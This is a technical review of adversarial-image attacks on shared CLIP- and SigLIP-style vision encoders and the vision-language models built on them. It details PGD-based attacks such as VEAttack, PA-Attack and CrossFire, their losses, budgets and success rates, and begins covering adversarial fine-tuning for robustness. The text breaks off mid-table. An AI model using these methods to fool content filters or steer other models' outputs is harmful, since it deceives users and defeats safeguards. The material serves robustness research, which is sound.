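# Attacking shared vision encoders and building adversarially robust CLIP-style encoders

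## How one image encoder comes to serve many systems, and what an adversarial image is

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors, lists of numbers that other software can compare or process further. These vectors are the image's embedding. Training a good encoder takes a lot of data and hardware, so most developers download one that is already trained, and a photo search, a content filter and a chatbot that accepts pictures may all use the same one. An attacker can drastically change an image's embedding by changing its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and every system built on the encoder then receives an embedding that misrepresents the image. Researchers call such an image adversarial. An encoder is adversarially robust to the extent that these pixel changes have little effect on its embeddings.

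### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Most of these encoders follow the design of CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. Each network ends in a linear projection into the same space, so a photograph and a sentence become vectors with the same number of dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how well the two vectors agree. It is their dot product after both are scaled to length 1, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

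Training proceeds in batches of N image–caption pairs (32,768 at a time for CLIP). The two encoders embed everything in the batch, and the training code computes the similarity of every image with every caption. Of those N × N combinations, only N are real pairs. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image i and caption j, multiplied by a scale factor that the model also learns. The loss is then

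$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first term is small when image i matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when caption i matches its own image better than the other images. The loss is called "contrastive" because it compares each correct pair with mismatched ones. It does not penalise large changes in the embedding caused by small changes in the pixels.

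A trained CLIP can sort images into classes that nobody trained it on, which is what "zero-shot" means here. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the class whose sentence lies closest to the image. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write φ for the image encoder, ψ for the text encoder and $t_k$ for the sentence of class k, which gives the rule

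$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)),\qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{\langle u,v\rangle}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}.$$

With this method, Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Because the text vectors stay fixed once computed, the predicted class depends only on φ(x), so an attacker who can control φ(x) can choose the class.

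SigLIP, a later family from Google, keeps the two encoders but changes the loss so that each of the N × N combinations is classified separately as a match or not. Its successor, SigLIP 2, came in four sizes, from 86 million to about a billion parameters. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report in *SigLIP 2* that the "L" size reaches 82.5% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet at 256 pixels, against 75.5% for the comparable CLIP at 224. They kept the old architecture so that existing users could swap in the new weights and change little else.

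### From pixels to the language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images through an image encoder. The encoder is nearly always a vision transformer, which first cuts the image into square patches. CLIP's ViT-L/14, the most often reused version, has patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so a 224-pixel image yields 16 × 16 = 256 patches and a 336-pixel image yields 576. The network turns each patch into a vector and adds one extra vector, the class token, which gathers information about the whole image. All these vectors then exchange information through a stack of layers. For a 224-pixel image, the output is one class token and 256 patch tokens, with each patch token a list of 1,024 numbers.

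Zero-shot classification with CLIP uses only the class token, which summarizes the image in a single vector. SigLIP models have no class token, so a small attention layer at the end pools the patch tokens into a summary vector. Most VLMs use the patch tokens instead of the summary, because a question about a street sign in one corner needs detail that a single vector may have lost. Attacks on the zero-shot classifier and on the VLM are therefore related, but the first targets the summary vector and the second usually targets the patch tokens.

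LLaVA, an open VLM introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), shows the rest of the path in its simplest form. The encoder g turns the image $X_v$ into features, and a matrix W converts them to the size of the language model's word vectors:

$$Z_v=g(X_v),\qquad H_v=W\cdot Z_v.$$

For the next version, LLaVA-1.5, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer network and raised the resolution to 336 pixels. In the configuration that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, this projection layer turns 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each into 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers each. The new vectors go in front of the user's question, and the language model processes the whole sequence as if it were text. Because the model never receives the pixels, it can't check a corrupted embedding against the image.

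Newer models pass image features to the language model in more complicated ways. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-VL compresses each 2 × 2 block of patch features into one token and also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. An attack on only the encoder's final output therefore targets only part of what the language model receives. Google's Gemma 4 pools more coarsely than Qwen3-VL. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes pooling 3 × 3 blocks of 16 × 16 pixel patches, so each token represents a square 48 pixels wide.

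### Which encoders current models share

Two VLMs strictly share an encoder only if the encoder weights are identical. This is the case when both developers start from the same checkpoint and freeze it, meaning that they leave its weights unchanged while training everything else. LLaVA is trained this way. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) describe a first stage that trains the projection layer and a second that trains the projection layer and the language model together, with the encoder unchanged in both. Schlarmann and colleagues chose LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo for their tests because both use the original CLIP ViT-L/14 with different language models.

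Researchers have long used LLaVA-1.5 for experiments. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), a paper on fusing features from several encoder layers, still tests on it, and so do Malik and colleagues. A good deal of the evidence on robustness therefore concerns its 2021 encoder, which the larger open models have since replaced.

SigLIP has largely taken its place. Google's Gemma 3 contains a 400-million-parameter SigLIP encoder that, according to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), stayed frozen while the language model was trained. Among smaller projects, *Firebolt-VL* (2026) takes its visual features from SigLIP, and *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), a Spanish-language cybersecurity model, uses the 400-million-parameter SigLIP and freezes it by default, partly because freezing halves the memory needed for activations. Tschannen and colleagues also froze the encoder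 in their VLM tests, saying this has "essentially no impact on quality". SigLIP 2 beat the original SigLIP across model sizes and resolutions in those tests, though its own developers ran the comparison. To compare encoders in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 small VLMs from 70 encoders and three language models. They froze the encoder in each and trained only the projection layer and the language model.

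The large open model families, by contrast, train the encoder further. Qwen3-VL starts from SigLIP 2 checkpoints, using the 400-million-parameter size by default and a 300-million one for the 2B and 4B models. Its developers first continued training the encoder on images of varying resolution. They then froze it for a short alignment stage of 67 billion tokens, and after that trained every weight in the system, including the encoder, on roughly 2.1 trillion more. The resulting encoder is related to SigLIP 2 but no longer identical to it. Joint training with the language model likewise adapted InternVL3-14B's encoder, the 300-million-parameter InternViT. A perturbation computed on the public SigLIP 2 checkpoint may still work on Qwen3-VL, but that depends on how well it transfers between the related networks, which has to be measured.

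Models fine-tuned from the same base model can still share its encoder, though. *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models* (2026) fine-tuned the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL with the encoder frozen, having found that unfreezing it brought no meaningful improvement. *Read Before You Use* (2026) froze both the encoder and the layer that merges its tokens. Models made this way keep Qwen3-VL's encoder unchanged, so an attacker who has downloaded the base model already has their exact encoder. For someone checking exposure today, this reuse of a base model's encoder probably matters as much as the old dependence on CLIP.

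Google's model card for *Gemma 4 31B* lists an image encoder of about 550 million parameters for that model, one of about 150 million for the two smallest Gemma 4 models, and none for the 12B. In the 12B, the language model's own layers process the image. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) corrupted the image positions at successive depths and found that the output depended strongly on them through layer 22, near the middle of the network. The 12B has no separate encoder to download and attack by itself, so an attacker would have to compute gradients through a large part of the language model.

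For this reason, claims in the attack literature that models share an encoder need some care. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names LLaVA, Yi-VL and DeepSeek-VL as models that pair a shared backbone such as CLIP with different language models. That fairly describes the design, but whether the weights match has to be checked for each model, by checkpoint name and by which weights were updated in training. Encoders can also be related without sharing any weights. The OpenCLIP project trained its models separately from OpenAI's, but *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that the two billion image–text pairs in LAION-2B, one of the project's main datasets, were selected using OpenAI's CLIP.

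### Why tiny changes add up

For a zero-shot classifier, Schlarmann and colleagues define an adversarial version z of an image x with correct class y by three conditions:

$$\arg\max_{k}\ \cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))\neq y,\qquad \|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\qquad z\in I.$$

The class comes out wrong, no pixel value has changed by more than ε, and z is still a valid image. The norm in the second condition is the largest change to any pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget. A colour image stores red, green and blue values from 0 to 255 for each pixel. Software usually rescales these to between 0 and 1, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value move up or down by at most four of the original steps, which few people would notice.

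The reason that so little can be enough is easiest to see in a model far simpler than an encoder. Suppose a program scores an image by multiplying each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adding up the results. To raise the score as much as the budget allows, add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) made this argument famous, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) restates it compactly: the perturbation is ε·sign(w), and the score moves by

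$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon\, n\,\overline{|w|}.$$

A 224 × 224 colour image has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. With ε = 4/255 the score moves by about 2,361 times the mean absolute weight, although no single value contributed more than 4/255 of its own weight. Now give the same changes random signs. Most of them cancel, and if the weights are all about the same size the score typically moves by only ε√n, or about 6 times that size. This is why a model can shrug off noise and still fail against a perturbation of equal strength that somebody has computed. (The 2,361 is an upper limit. A value already at 254 can rise by only one step, so real images give the attacker slightly less room.)

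Researchers dispute how much of this carries over to deep networks. The 2014 paper hypothesised that they are "too linear" to resist such perturbations, and its one-step method, which uses the sign of the gradient in place of the sign of the weights, fooled a wide variety of models. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured networks' behaviour along the line from an image to its adversarial version and found it less linear than in random directions, which contradicts the linearity assumption behind that hypothesis. The sum above is best taken as a demonstration that high dimension makes small changes dangerous, not as a full explanation of what happens inside an encoder.

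### Projected gradient descent

If the network bends along the way, a direction computed at the start goes stale. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the direction at each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) the update is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\right),$$

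where θ stands for the network's weights, L for a loss that grows as the output gets worse, α for the step size and Π for the operation that brings the image back within the budget. In practice an attack runs as follows.

1. Add random noise within the budget to the original image.
2. Run the result through the network and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. The network's weights stay fixed.
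4. Move each value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
5. Clip each value to within ε of the original, then to the valid range, a requirement that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) spells out.
6. Go back to step 2, for anything from ten to several hundred rounds.

With ε = 4/255 and α = 1/255, a pixel value that starts at 120 can move between 116 and 124. Four upward steps take it to 124, and a fifth leaves it there. The random start matters more for encoders than for classifiers. If the loss is the distance between the new embedding and the original one, it is at its minimum of zero at the original image, so the gradient there gives no direction to move in.

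APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically. It is part of AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for testing robustness claims. Both PGD and APGD can be untargeted, raising the loss on the correct answer until the model gives a different one, or targeted, lowering the loss on an answer the attacker chooses. With ε = 4/255, Schlarmann and colleagues made LLaVA respond to a photograph of a busy street with an invitation to visit a web address.

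### What the attacker can see

PGD needs gradients, which can't be computed without access to the model's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole VLM and computes gradients from the text output back through the language model, the projection layer and the encoder. The resulting image is tailored to one question and often fails on others, as Mei and colleagues observe. A gray-box attacker has only part of the model, here the encoder f, and looks for a perturbation δ within the budget that makes f(x + δ) as different from f(x) as possible. This attack needs no question and no language model, so it takes far less computation. An encoder of CLIP's size has about 300 million parameters, while LLaVA-1.5's language model has 7 billion. A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals and usually crafts the image on another model, hoping it will also work on the target.

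When a VLM contains a public encoder with its weights frozen, an attacker can get gray-box access by downloading that encoder. If the developer has trained the encoder further and kept the result private, the public version is only a related model to practise on, and the attack becomes black-box. Researchers also use these labels differently. Malik and colleagues apply "black-box" to an attacker who has the deployed model's architecture, weights and gradients, and lacks only knowledge of what the user does to the image before it goes in. Under the definitions above, that attacker is very nearly white-box, so a robustness figure from such a test should be reported with its threat model.

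### Adversarial training

The main way to make a network robust is to train it on the images that break it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* framed this as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\right].$$

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the loss under the current weights. In the outer problem, the trainer adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Training alternates between the two, and the attacker must compute new perturbations for every batch because the weights have changed since the last one.

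Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses PGD to approximate the solution. Schlarmann and colleagues took ten steps per image when they fine-tuned CLIP. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the encoder, so one update takes around eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. The approximation also limits what can be guaranteed about the trained network, because the training images were only the worst that ten steps could find.

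The formula doesn't specify what L measures or which weights θ includes. L can be a zero-shot classifier's error on a list of class names. It can also be the distance between the adversarial image's embedding and the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean image, which requires no labels. In both cases θ includes only the image encoder's weights. Malik and colleagues instead compute L from the VLM's whole text output and update the projection layer and the language model. This helped only when the image encoder was already robust.

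## Attacking the encoder with a perturbation made for one image

An attacker who has the image encoder and one photograph to corrupt still has several decisions to make. Write f(x) for the embedding of image x and D for some measure of distance between embeddings. An untargeted attack moves the embedding as far as possible from where it was, and a targeted attack brings it as close as possible to another embedding t, which the attacker has chosen:

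$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(f(x+\delta),t\big).$$

The attacker must also choose whether to use the class token or the patch tokens as f(x), and whether D depends on the angle between vectors (cosine similarity) or the straight-line distance between them (Euclidean distance). On LLaVA, the choice of D alone can determine whether an attack destroys nearly all of a caption's quality or only about two thirds of it.

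### From the class token to the patch tokens

The usual baseline for untargeted attacks comes from AttackVLM, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2023. They computed perturbations on public encoders such as CLIP and used them against other VLMs. In the image-to-image variant, AttackVLM-ii, the loss compares the embedding of one image with that of another. Later researchers run an untargeted form of it, in which the attacker minimises the cosine similarity between the class tokens c of the perturbed and the original image:

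$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \cos\big(c(x+\delta),\,c(x)\big).$$

This loss is the obvious choice for attacking a zero-shot classifier, which uses the class token. Most VLMs use the patch tokens instead, so the attack harms them only because pixel changes that disturb the class token also disturb the patch tokens to some extent.

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, attacked the patch tokens directly. (The same group later published PA-Attack.) With f(x)_j for the j-th of N patch tokens, their attack solves

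$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x+\delta)_j,\,f(x)_j\big).$$

They ran 100 steps of PGD on CLIP ViT-L/14 with a step size of 1/255, then gave the perturbed images to VLMs that contain this encoder. The table below shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. CIDEr measures how well a caption matches human-written captions of the same image, here a COCO photograph. VQAv2 consists of general questions about images, scored by accuracy, and POPE consists of questions about whether a named object is in the image, scored by F1. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

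| Loss used in the attack | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 | POPE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 115.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 |
| Class token, cosine | 43.6 | 25.5 | 50.0 | 59.1 |
| Class and patch tokens, cosine | 22.0 | 10.5 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
| Patch tokens, cosine | 10.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 | 42.8 |
| Patch tokens, Euclidean | 46.9 | 39.6 | 53.6 | 64.3 |
| Patch tokens, KL divergence | 70.0 | 34.3 | 33.2 | 60.5 |

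At 4/255, the class-token attack lowers the caption score from 115.5 to 25.5, and the patch-token attack lowers it to 7.1. Testing an encoder for VLM use with the class-token attack alone would therefore overestimate its robustness. Adding the class token to the patch-token loss weakens the attack, presumably because the same small perturbation then has to disrupt both kinds of token.

The last rows show that the advantage of attacking patch tokens depends on measuring their change by angle. With Euclidean distance, the patch-token attack leaves a caption score of 39.6, which is worse for the attacker than the class-token attack. Mei and colleagues suggest that a Euclidean loss can grow by concentrating the change in a few dimensions to which the projection layer may be insensitive, whereas cosine similarity forces the whole vector to change direction. The choice of distance seems to matter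 little for the class token, since a Euclidean attack on it left a score of 25.2 in what appears to be the same 4/255 setting. KL divergence (a measure of difference between probability distributions) did more damage than cosine similarity on VQAv2 at 4/255, although Mei and colleagues describe cosine similarity as consistently the strongest choice.

Readers are most likely to see two figures: a 94.5% loss in captioning and a 75.7% loss in visual question answering. Both are averages over OpenFlamingo-9B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, at 4/255. The visual question answering figure comes from TextVQA, where the model has to read text in the image. The average loss on VQAv2 was 45.2%.

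Question answering may hold up better than captioning partly because the language model's output tokens attend less to the image and more to the instruction. Mei and colleagues found that attention to the image averaged 0.10 in captioning and 0.08 in VQAv2, while attention to the instruction averaged 0.35 and 0.47. The 0.02 difference in attention to the image seems too small to be the whole explanation. Guessing probably contributes as well, because the wording of a question often gives away a likely answer. In their later work on PA-Attack, Mei and colleagues show that a language model asked about the colour of a zebra can answer "black and white" whatever the encoder has passed to it.

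Other gray-box attacks beat VEAttack on some tests. VT-Attack, an older method that also uses text and ran for 1,000 steps, reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's VQAv2 score to 21.4% at 4/255, compared with 38.4% for VEAttack. On OpenFlamingo, the class-token attack reduced the POPE score to 48.1, while VEAttack reduced it only to 59.6.

VEAttack, the patch-token attack, also works on a zero-shot classifier. Without an attack, the smaller CLIP ViT-B/32 had a mean accuracy of 58.8% over twelve classification datasets. With perturbations of up to 4/255, accuracy fell to 12.3% under a Euclidean attack on the class token and to 7.3% under VEAttack. These two attacks differ in both token and distance measure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. An attack that used the class names in its loss reduced accuracy to 1.3%.

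### Why the change reaches the language model

Mei and colleagues support their choice of target with two propositions. The first concerns the projection layer. Let $\Delta z_v$ be the change in the patch tokens, arranged as a matrix with one row per patch, and suppose the projection is a single matrix $W_a$. The change in what the language model receives is then $\Delta z_m=\Delta z_v W_a$. A matrix stretches or shrinks vectors by different factors in different directions, and its smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}(W_a)$, is the smallest of these factors when the output has at least as many dimensions as the input. So

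$$\|\Delta z_m\|_F\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(W_a)\,\|\Delta z_v\|_F ,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If the smallest singular value is above zero, no change in the patch tokens can vanish on its way to the language model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B they measured a value of about 0.597.

The proposition doesn't quite cover that measurement, because LLaVA-1.5 replaces the original LLaVA's matrix with a two-layer network, and the nonlinear step between the layers can erase differences that either matrix alone would preserve. The guarantee would also fail for a model that pools by averaging neighbouring patch vectors, since changes that cancel within a block disappear. And a lower bound on the change in the language model's input doesn't show that its answer will change. The proposition makes the attack plausible, but the evidence that it works has to come from the scores.

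The second proposition compares an attack that changes the class token with one that changes the patch tokens by the same total amount. Mei and colleagues trace how much of the class token's change reaches the patch tokens through a single attention layer, assuming that every token attends to all $n_v+1$ tokens about equally. The layer's value matrix transforms each token before attention mixes them, and σ denotes the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch a vector.

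1. Going backwards from the class token to the layer's input, nearly the whole change lands on the class token's own input, because the layer adds its input to its output unchanged. Each patch receives at most about σ/(n_v+1) of it.
2. Going forwards again, each patch token attends to the altered class token, which changes it by up to about σ/(n_v+1).
3. It also attends to all the slightly altered patches, which together contribute about σ²/(n_v+1), and its own altered input adds another σ/(n_v+1).
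4. The total per patch is at most about (2σ+σ²)/(n_v+1). Summing squares over n_v patches and taking the root multiplies this by √n_v, which gives roughly (2σ+σ²)/√n_v.

With σ close to 1, the result is

$$\frac{\|\Delta z_m\|_F\ \text{(class token attacked)}}{\|\Delta z_m\|_F\ \text{(patch tokens attacked)}}\ \le\ \frac{3+\varepsilon_V}{\sqrt{n_v}},$$

where $\varepsilon_V$ is a small constant that has nothing to do with the perturbation budget. For 256 patch tokens the bound is about 3/16, or 0.19. For the 576 patches of a 336-pixel image it would be 0.125.

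This bound is less reliable than its form suggests. Mei and colleagues measured σ at 1.23 in the encoder's last layer, which raises the bound for 256 patches to about 0.25. In the final step they divide one lower bound by another, which doesn't limit the ratio of the changes themselves. They also extend the argument from one layer to the whole encoder by assuming that the earlier layers preserve the size of the change. Their direct measurements are better evidence. At every budget they tried, attacking the patch tokens changed both the encoder's output and the projected vectors much more than attacking the class token did. But a small change in the vectors doesn't guarantee a small change in the text, since the class-token attack still lowers LLaVA's caption score by about 78% at 4/255.

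### How little the rest of the model adds

To test whether gradients from the language model would make an attack through the encoder much stronger, Mei and colleagues added all the language model's hidden states to the loss. At 4/255, the caption score fell from 6.3 to 5.4 on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, and rose slightly on COCO, from 7.1 to 7.3. The running time on Flickr30k increased from 50 minutes to more than three hours.

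A white-box attacker who already knows the question can still do better than by attacking the encoder alone. Running APGD through all of LLaVA-1.5-7B lowered VQAv2 accuracy to 25.3%, compared with 38.4% for VEAttack. But the images APGD produced for VQAv2 lowered the COCO caption score only to 58.5, about half the original, while VEAttack's images lowered it to 7.1 without being recomputed for the new task. An attacker who posts an image online and can't predict what users will ask about it has good reason to prefer the encoder attack.

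Mei and colleagues estimated that VEAttack was about eight times faster than a white-box ensemble of attacks. On COCO, they estimated 41.9 hours for the ensemble and 5.3 hours for VEAttack, but that VEAttack run used 50 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. With 100 steps and a budget of 4/255, VEAttack took 8.5 hours, which is about five times faster than the ensemble. The ensemble also did more damage, reducing the caption score on COCO to 3.1 and accuracy on TextVQA to 0.0%, compared with 7.1 and 10.1% for VEAttack. Using fewer steps weakened VEAttack only slightly, and ten were enough for a loss of 84.4%. Raising the budget beyond 8/255 did little additional damage.

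### Giving an untargeted attack a direction

VEAttack pushes the embedding away from the original without specifying where it should go. In PA-Attack, Mei and colleagues found that such an attack tends to concentrate on a few patch tokens. Other tokens keep much of their content, so some information about the image survives. In one example, after a street scene was attacked through the class token, the model's caption still mentioned a man walking. The model also correctly answered separate questions about whether someone was crossing the street and whether there was a man in the scene.

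Their remedy is to give the embedding somewhere to go. They encode 3,000 COCO images that are not in the test set, compress the features to 1,024 dimensions and sort the images into 20 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Averaging the original features within each cluster gives 20 "prototypes", each with one vector per patch position. For a new image, the attack selects the prototype p with the lowest cosine similarity to the image's own embedding. With v for the clean patch tokens and v′ for the perturbed ones, it then maximises

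$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\Big[-\cos(v_j,v'_j)+\lambda\cos(v'_j,p_j)\Big].$$

The first term pushes each patch token away from its original and the second pulls it towards the prototype. Mei and colleagues set λ to 1. (One printed version of this loss has an extra minus sign in front, which would reverse the attack under their own update rule.)

The weights $w_j$ concentrate the attack on the patches that matter most. Mei and colleagues compute them from the class token's attention to each patch in a middle layer of the encoder. This attention changes as the image changes, so they run 50 steps with weights from the clean image, recompute the weights on the perturbed image, and run another 100 steps.

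At 4/255, PA-Attack reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's caption score on COCO to 4.1, its accuracy to 5.1% on TextVQA and 32.5% on VQAv2, and its F1 score on POPE to 33.6. The average loss over five datasets was 79.0%, compared with 71.2% for VEAttack. Over all three VLMs in the main comparison, PA-Attack's average loss was 75.1%. VT-Attack again lowered VQAv2 accuracy more than PA-Attack did for both LLaVA models at 4/255, but not at 2/255.

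Part of PA-Attack's gain over VEAttack comes from running for 150 steps instead of 100 in the main comparison. Ablations on LLaVA-1.5-7B allow a fairer comparison at 150 steps, where the plain patch-token attack caused an average loss of 78.8% over four datasets and the full PA-Attack caused 83.7%. With 100 steps, the plain attack caused a loss of 76.7%. Most of the gain at equal steps came on TextVQA, where the loss rose from 77.9% to 86.3%, and on VQAv2, where it rose from 48.8% to 56.4%. Captioning had little room left for improvement. The prototype helped on all four datasets. Attention weights without a prototype had mixed effects, and recomputing them halfway mattered mainly on TextVQA.

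The prototype's dissimilarity matters less than the design suggests. The farthest prototype gave an average loss of 82.9% over three datasets, the nearest prototype 81.6%, and the plain mean of the guidance images 81.8%, compared with 78.1% for no guidance. The only bad target was a single very similar image (61.4%). Prototypes built from scanned documents worked nearly as well as those built from COCO photographs. The attack seems to benefit from any generic direction, and choosing the most distant prototype adds about a percentage point.

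PA-Attack did less well on newer models. With a budget of 8/255 and 300 steps, it lowered scores on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B by an average of 38.0%, compared with 33.4% for VEAttack. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, fell from 73.3% to 57.0%, while its score on an object-detection benchmark fell from 35.5 to 9.8. Qwen3-VL also uses features from other depths of its encoder, which may have helped it resist the attack. However, the tests differ from those used on LLaVA, and a model will look more robust on questions it can partly guess than on tasks that require it to locate objects.

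*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, August 2026) attacks the encoders of four recent models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, FastVLM-7B and Phi-3.5-Vision, using squared Euclidean distance and 50 steps. Each model then described the perturbed image in one sentence, and a separate language model judged whether the description kept the meaning of the original one. At the smallest budget, the meaning changed in at least 93% of cases for every model.

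That budget was 0.05, or about 13/255, roughly three times the 4/255 used on LLaVA. Their largest budget was 0.20, or 51/255. Their criterion is also easier to meet than a large drop in question-answering accuracy, since the new description only has to differ in meaning. The result extends the basic finding to four more recent VLMs, but it does not show that Euclidean distance is as good as cosine similarity, or that these models would fail at budgets as small as those that worked on LLaVA.

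### Steering an image towards a chosen meaning

A targeted attack needs something to aim for. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, showed that the target doesn't have to be an image. They worked with encoders such as ImageBind, which places images, text, sound and thermal images in one shared space. If θ encodes images and θ′ encodes the target's modality, the attack minimises

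$$1-\cos\big(\theta(x+\delta),\,\theta'(y_t)\big),$$

where $y_t$ is the target, for instance a sentence. They called the result an adversarial illusion, because a person still recognises the original picture while downstream software treats it as an instance of the target.

In ImageBind's space, an attack can bring an image much closer to a wrong label than an ordinary photograph is to its correct one. On 100 ImageNet images, the cosine similarity between image and label averaged 0.29 for correct labels and 0.09 for randomly chosen wrong ones. With a budget of 1/255, Zhang and colleagues raised the similarity to the wrong label to 0.57, and the zero-shot classifier chose the attacker's label for 93% of the images. At 4/255, the similarity was 0.87 and the success rate was 100%. These runs took 7,500 steps per image, far more than the untargeted attacks need.

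Zhang and colleagues then passed the embeddings to models that had played no part in computing the perturbation. BindDiffusion, which generates pictures from ImageBind embeddings, produced images that a classifier assigned to the attacker's label 64% of the time at 16/255. Embeddings of the unmodified photographs led to a correctly classified picture only 42% of the time, so the forgeries were easier to recognise than the real thing. In another test they aligned thermal images with the text "A criminal with a gun" and had the language model PandaGPT describe them. About two thirds of the descriptions mentioned something unsafe, compared with none for the originals. (JPEG compression stopped most illusions until the attackers included the compression in their gradients.)

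Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, argued that aligning an image directly with text wastes effort, because the two modalities occupy different parts of the embedding space. In ImageBind's space, a photograph of a tiger had a cosine similarity of 0.67 with a generated image of a tiger and 0.29 with the words "A huge tiger". Their attack, CrossFire, therefore turns the target text into a picture with an image generator and aligns the perturbed image with that picture. It minimises the squared distance between normalised embeddings, which equals 2 − 2cos(u, v). This is equivalent to maximising cosine similarity, so the attack's novelty is its choice of target.

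On ImageNet images at 4/255, Dou and colleagues used CrossFire to make BindDiffusion draw a tiger in 76% of cases and PandaGPT mention one in 72%. When they aligned the image with the text itself, the rates were 48% and 36%. But they tested this one phrase for all image datasets, and their classifier chose among only ten animals. CrossFire could impose a subject fairly reliably but had trouble with two elements at once. When the target was "A dog is playing ball", it succeeded in 56% of generated pictures and 14% of generated texts, even at 16/255.

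Another advantage of an image target, when the victim is an ordinary VLM, is that it can supply a target for everything the language model receives, including the patch tokens. A sentence has no patch tokens and supplies only a single vector, which is comparable with the image's summary vector. Zini and colleagues used image targets in their second experiment, with 1,000 randomly paired ImageNet photographs. In each pair, the perturbed version of the first photograph had to make the VLM describe the second. The table gives success rates in percent.

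| Model | Untargeted, budget 0.05 | Targeted, budget 0.05 | Targeted, budget 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7 | 9.2 | 25.0 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8 | 41.2 | 45.9 |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8 | 26.4 | 29.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Targeted attacks made Granite-Vision describe the attacker's chosen image instead of the original in more than 40% of cases, but they almost never worked on Phi-3.5-Vision, even at the largest perturbation budget. Zini and colleagues call Phi "highly robust" to targeted attacks. It was much less robust to untargeted ones, which made 93% of its descriptions lose the meaning of the original image even at the smallest budget. The untargeted figure is more relevant to whether an attacker could make a content filter miss a prohibited image, because any wrong description would be enough.

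## Attacks that carry across images, encoders and systems

OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5 share only their frozen CLIP encoder, so an attack that transfers between them most likely works through that encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues used white-box attacks on one system to perturb COCO photographs by up to 4/255, then had the other system caption them. They repeated the test after replacing the receiving system's encoder with TeCoA or FARE, robust versions of CLIP ViT-L/14 produced by adversarial fine-tuning. The table gives CIDEr scores, and the number after each encoder's name is the perturbation budget used in training, in units of 1/255.

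| Images made against | Captioned by | CLIP | TeCoA-2 | FARE-2 | TeCoA-4 | FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | OpenFlamingo | 79.7 | 73.5 | 79.1 | 66.9 | 74.1 |
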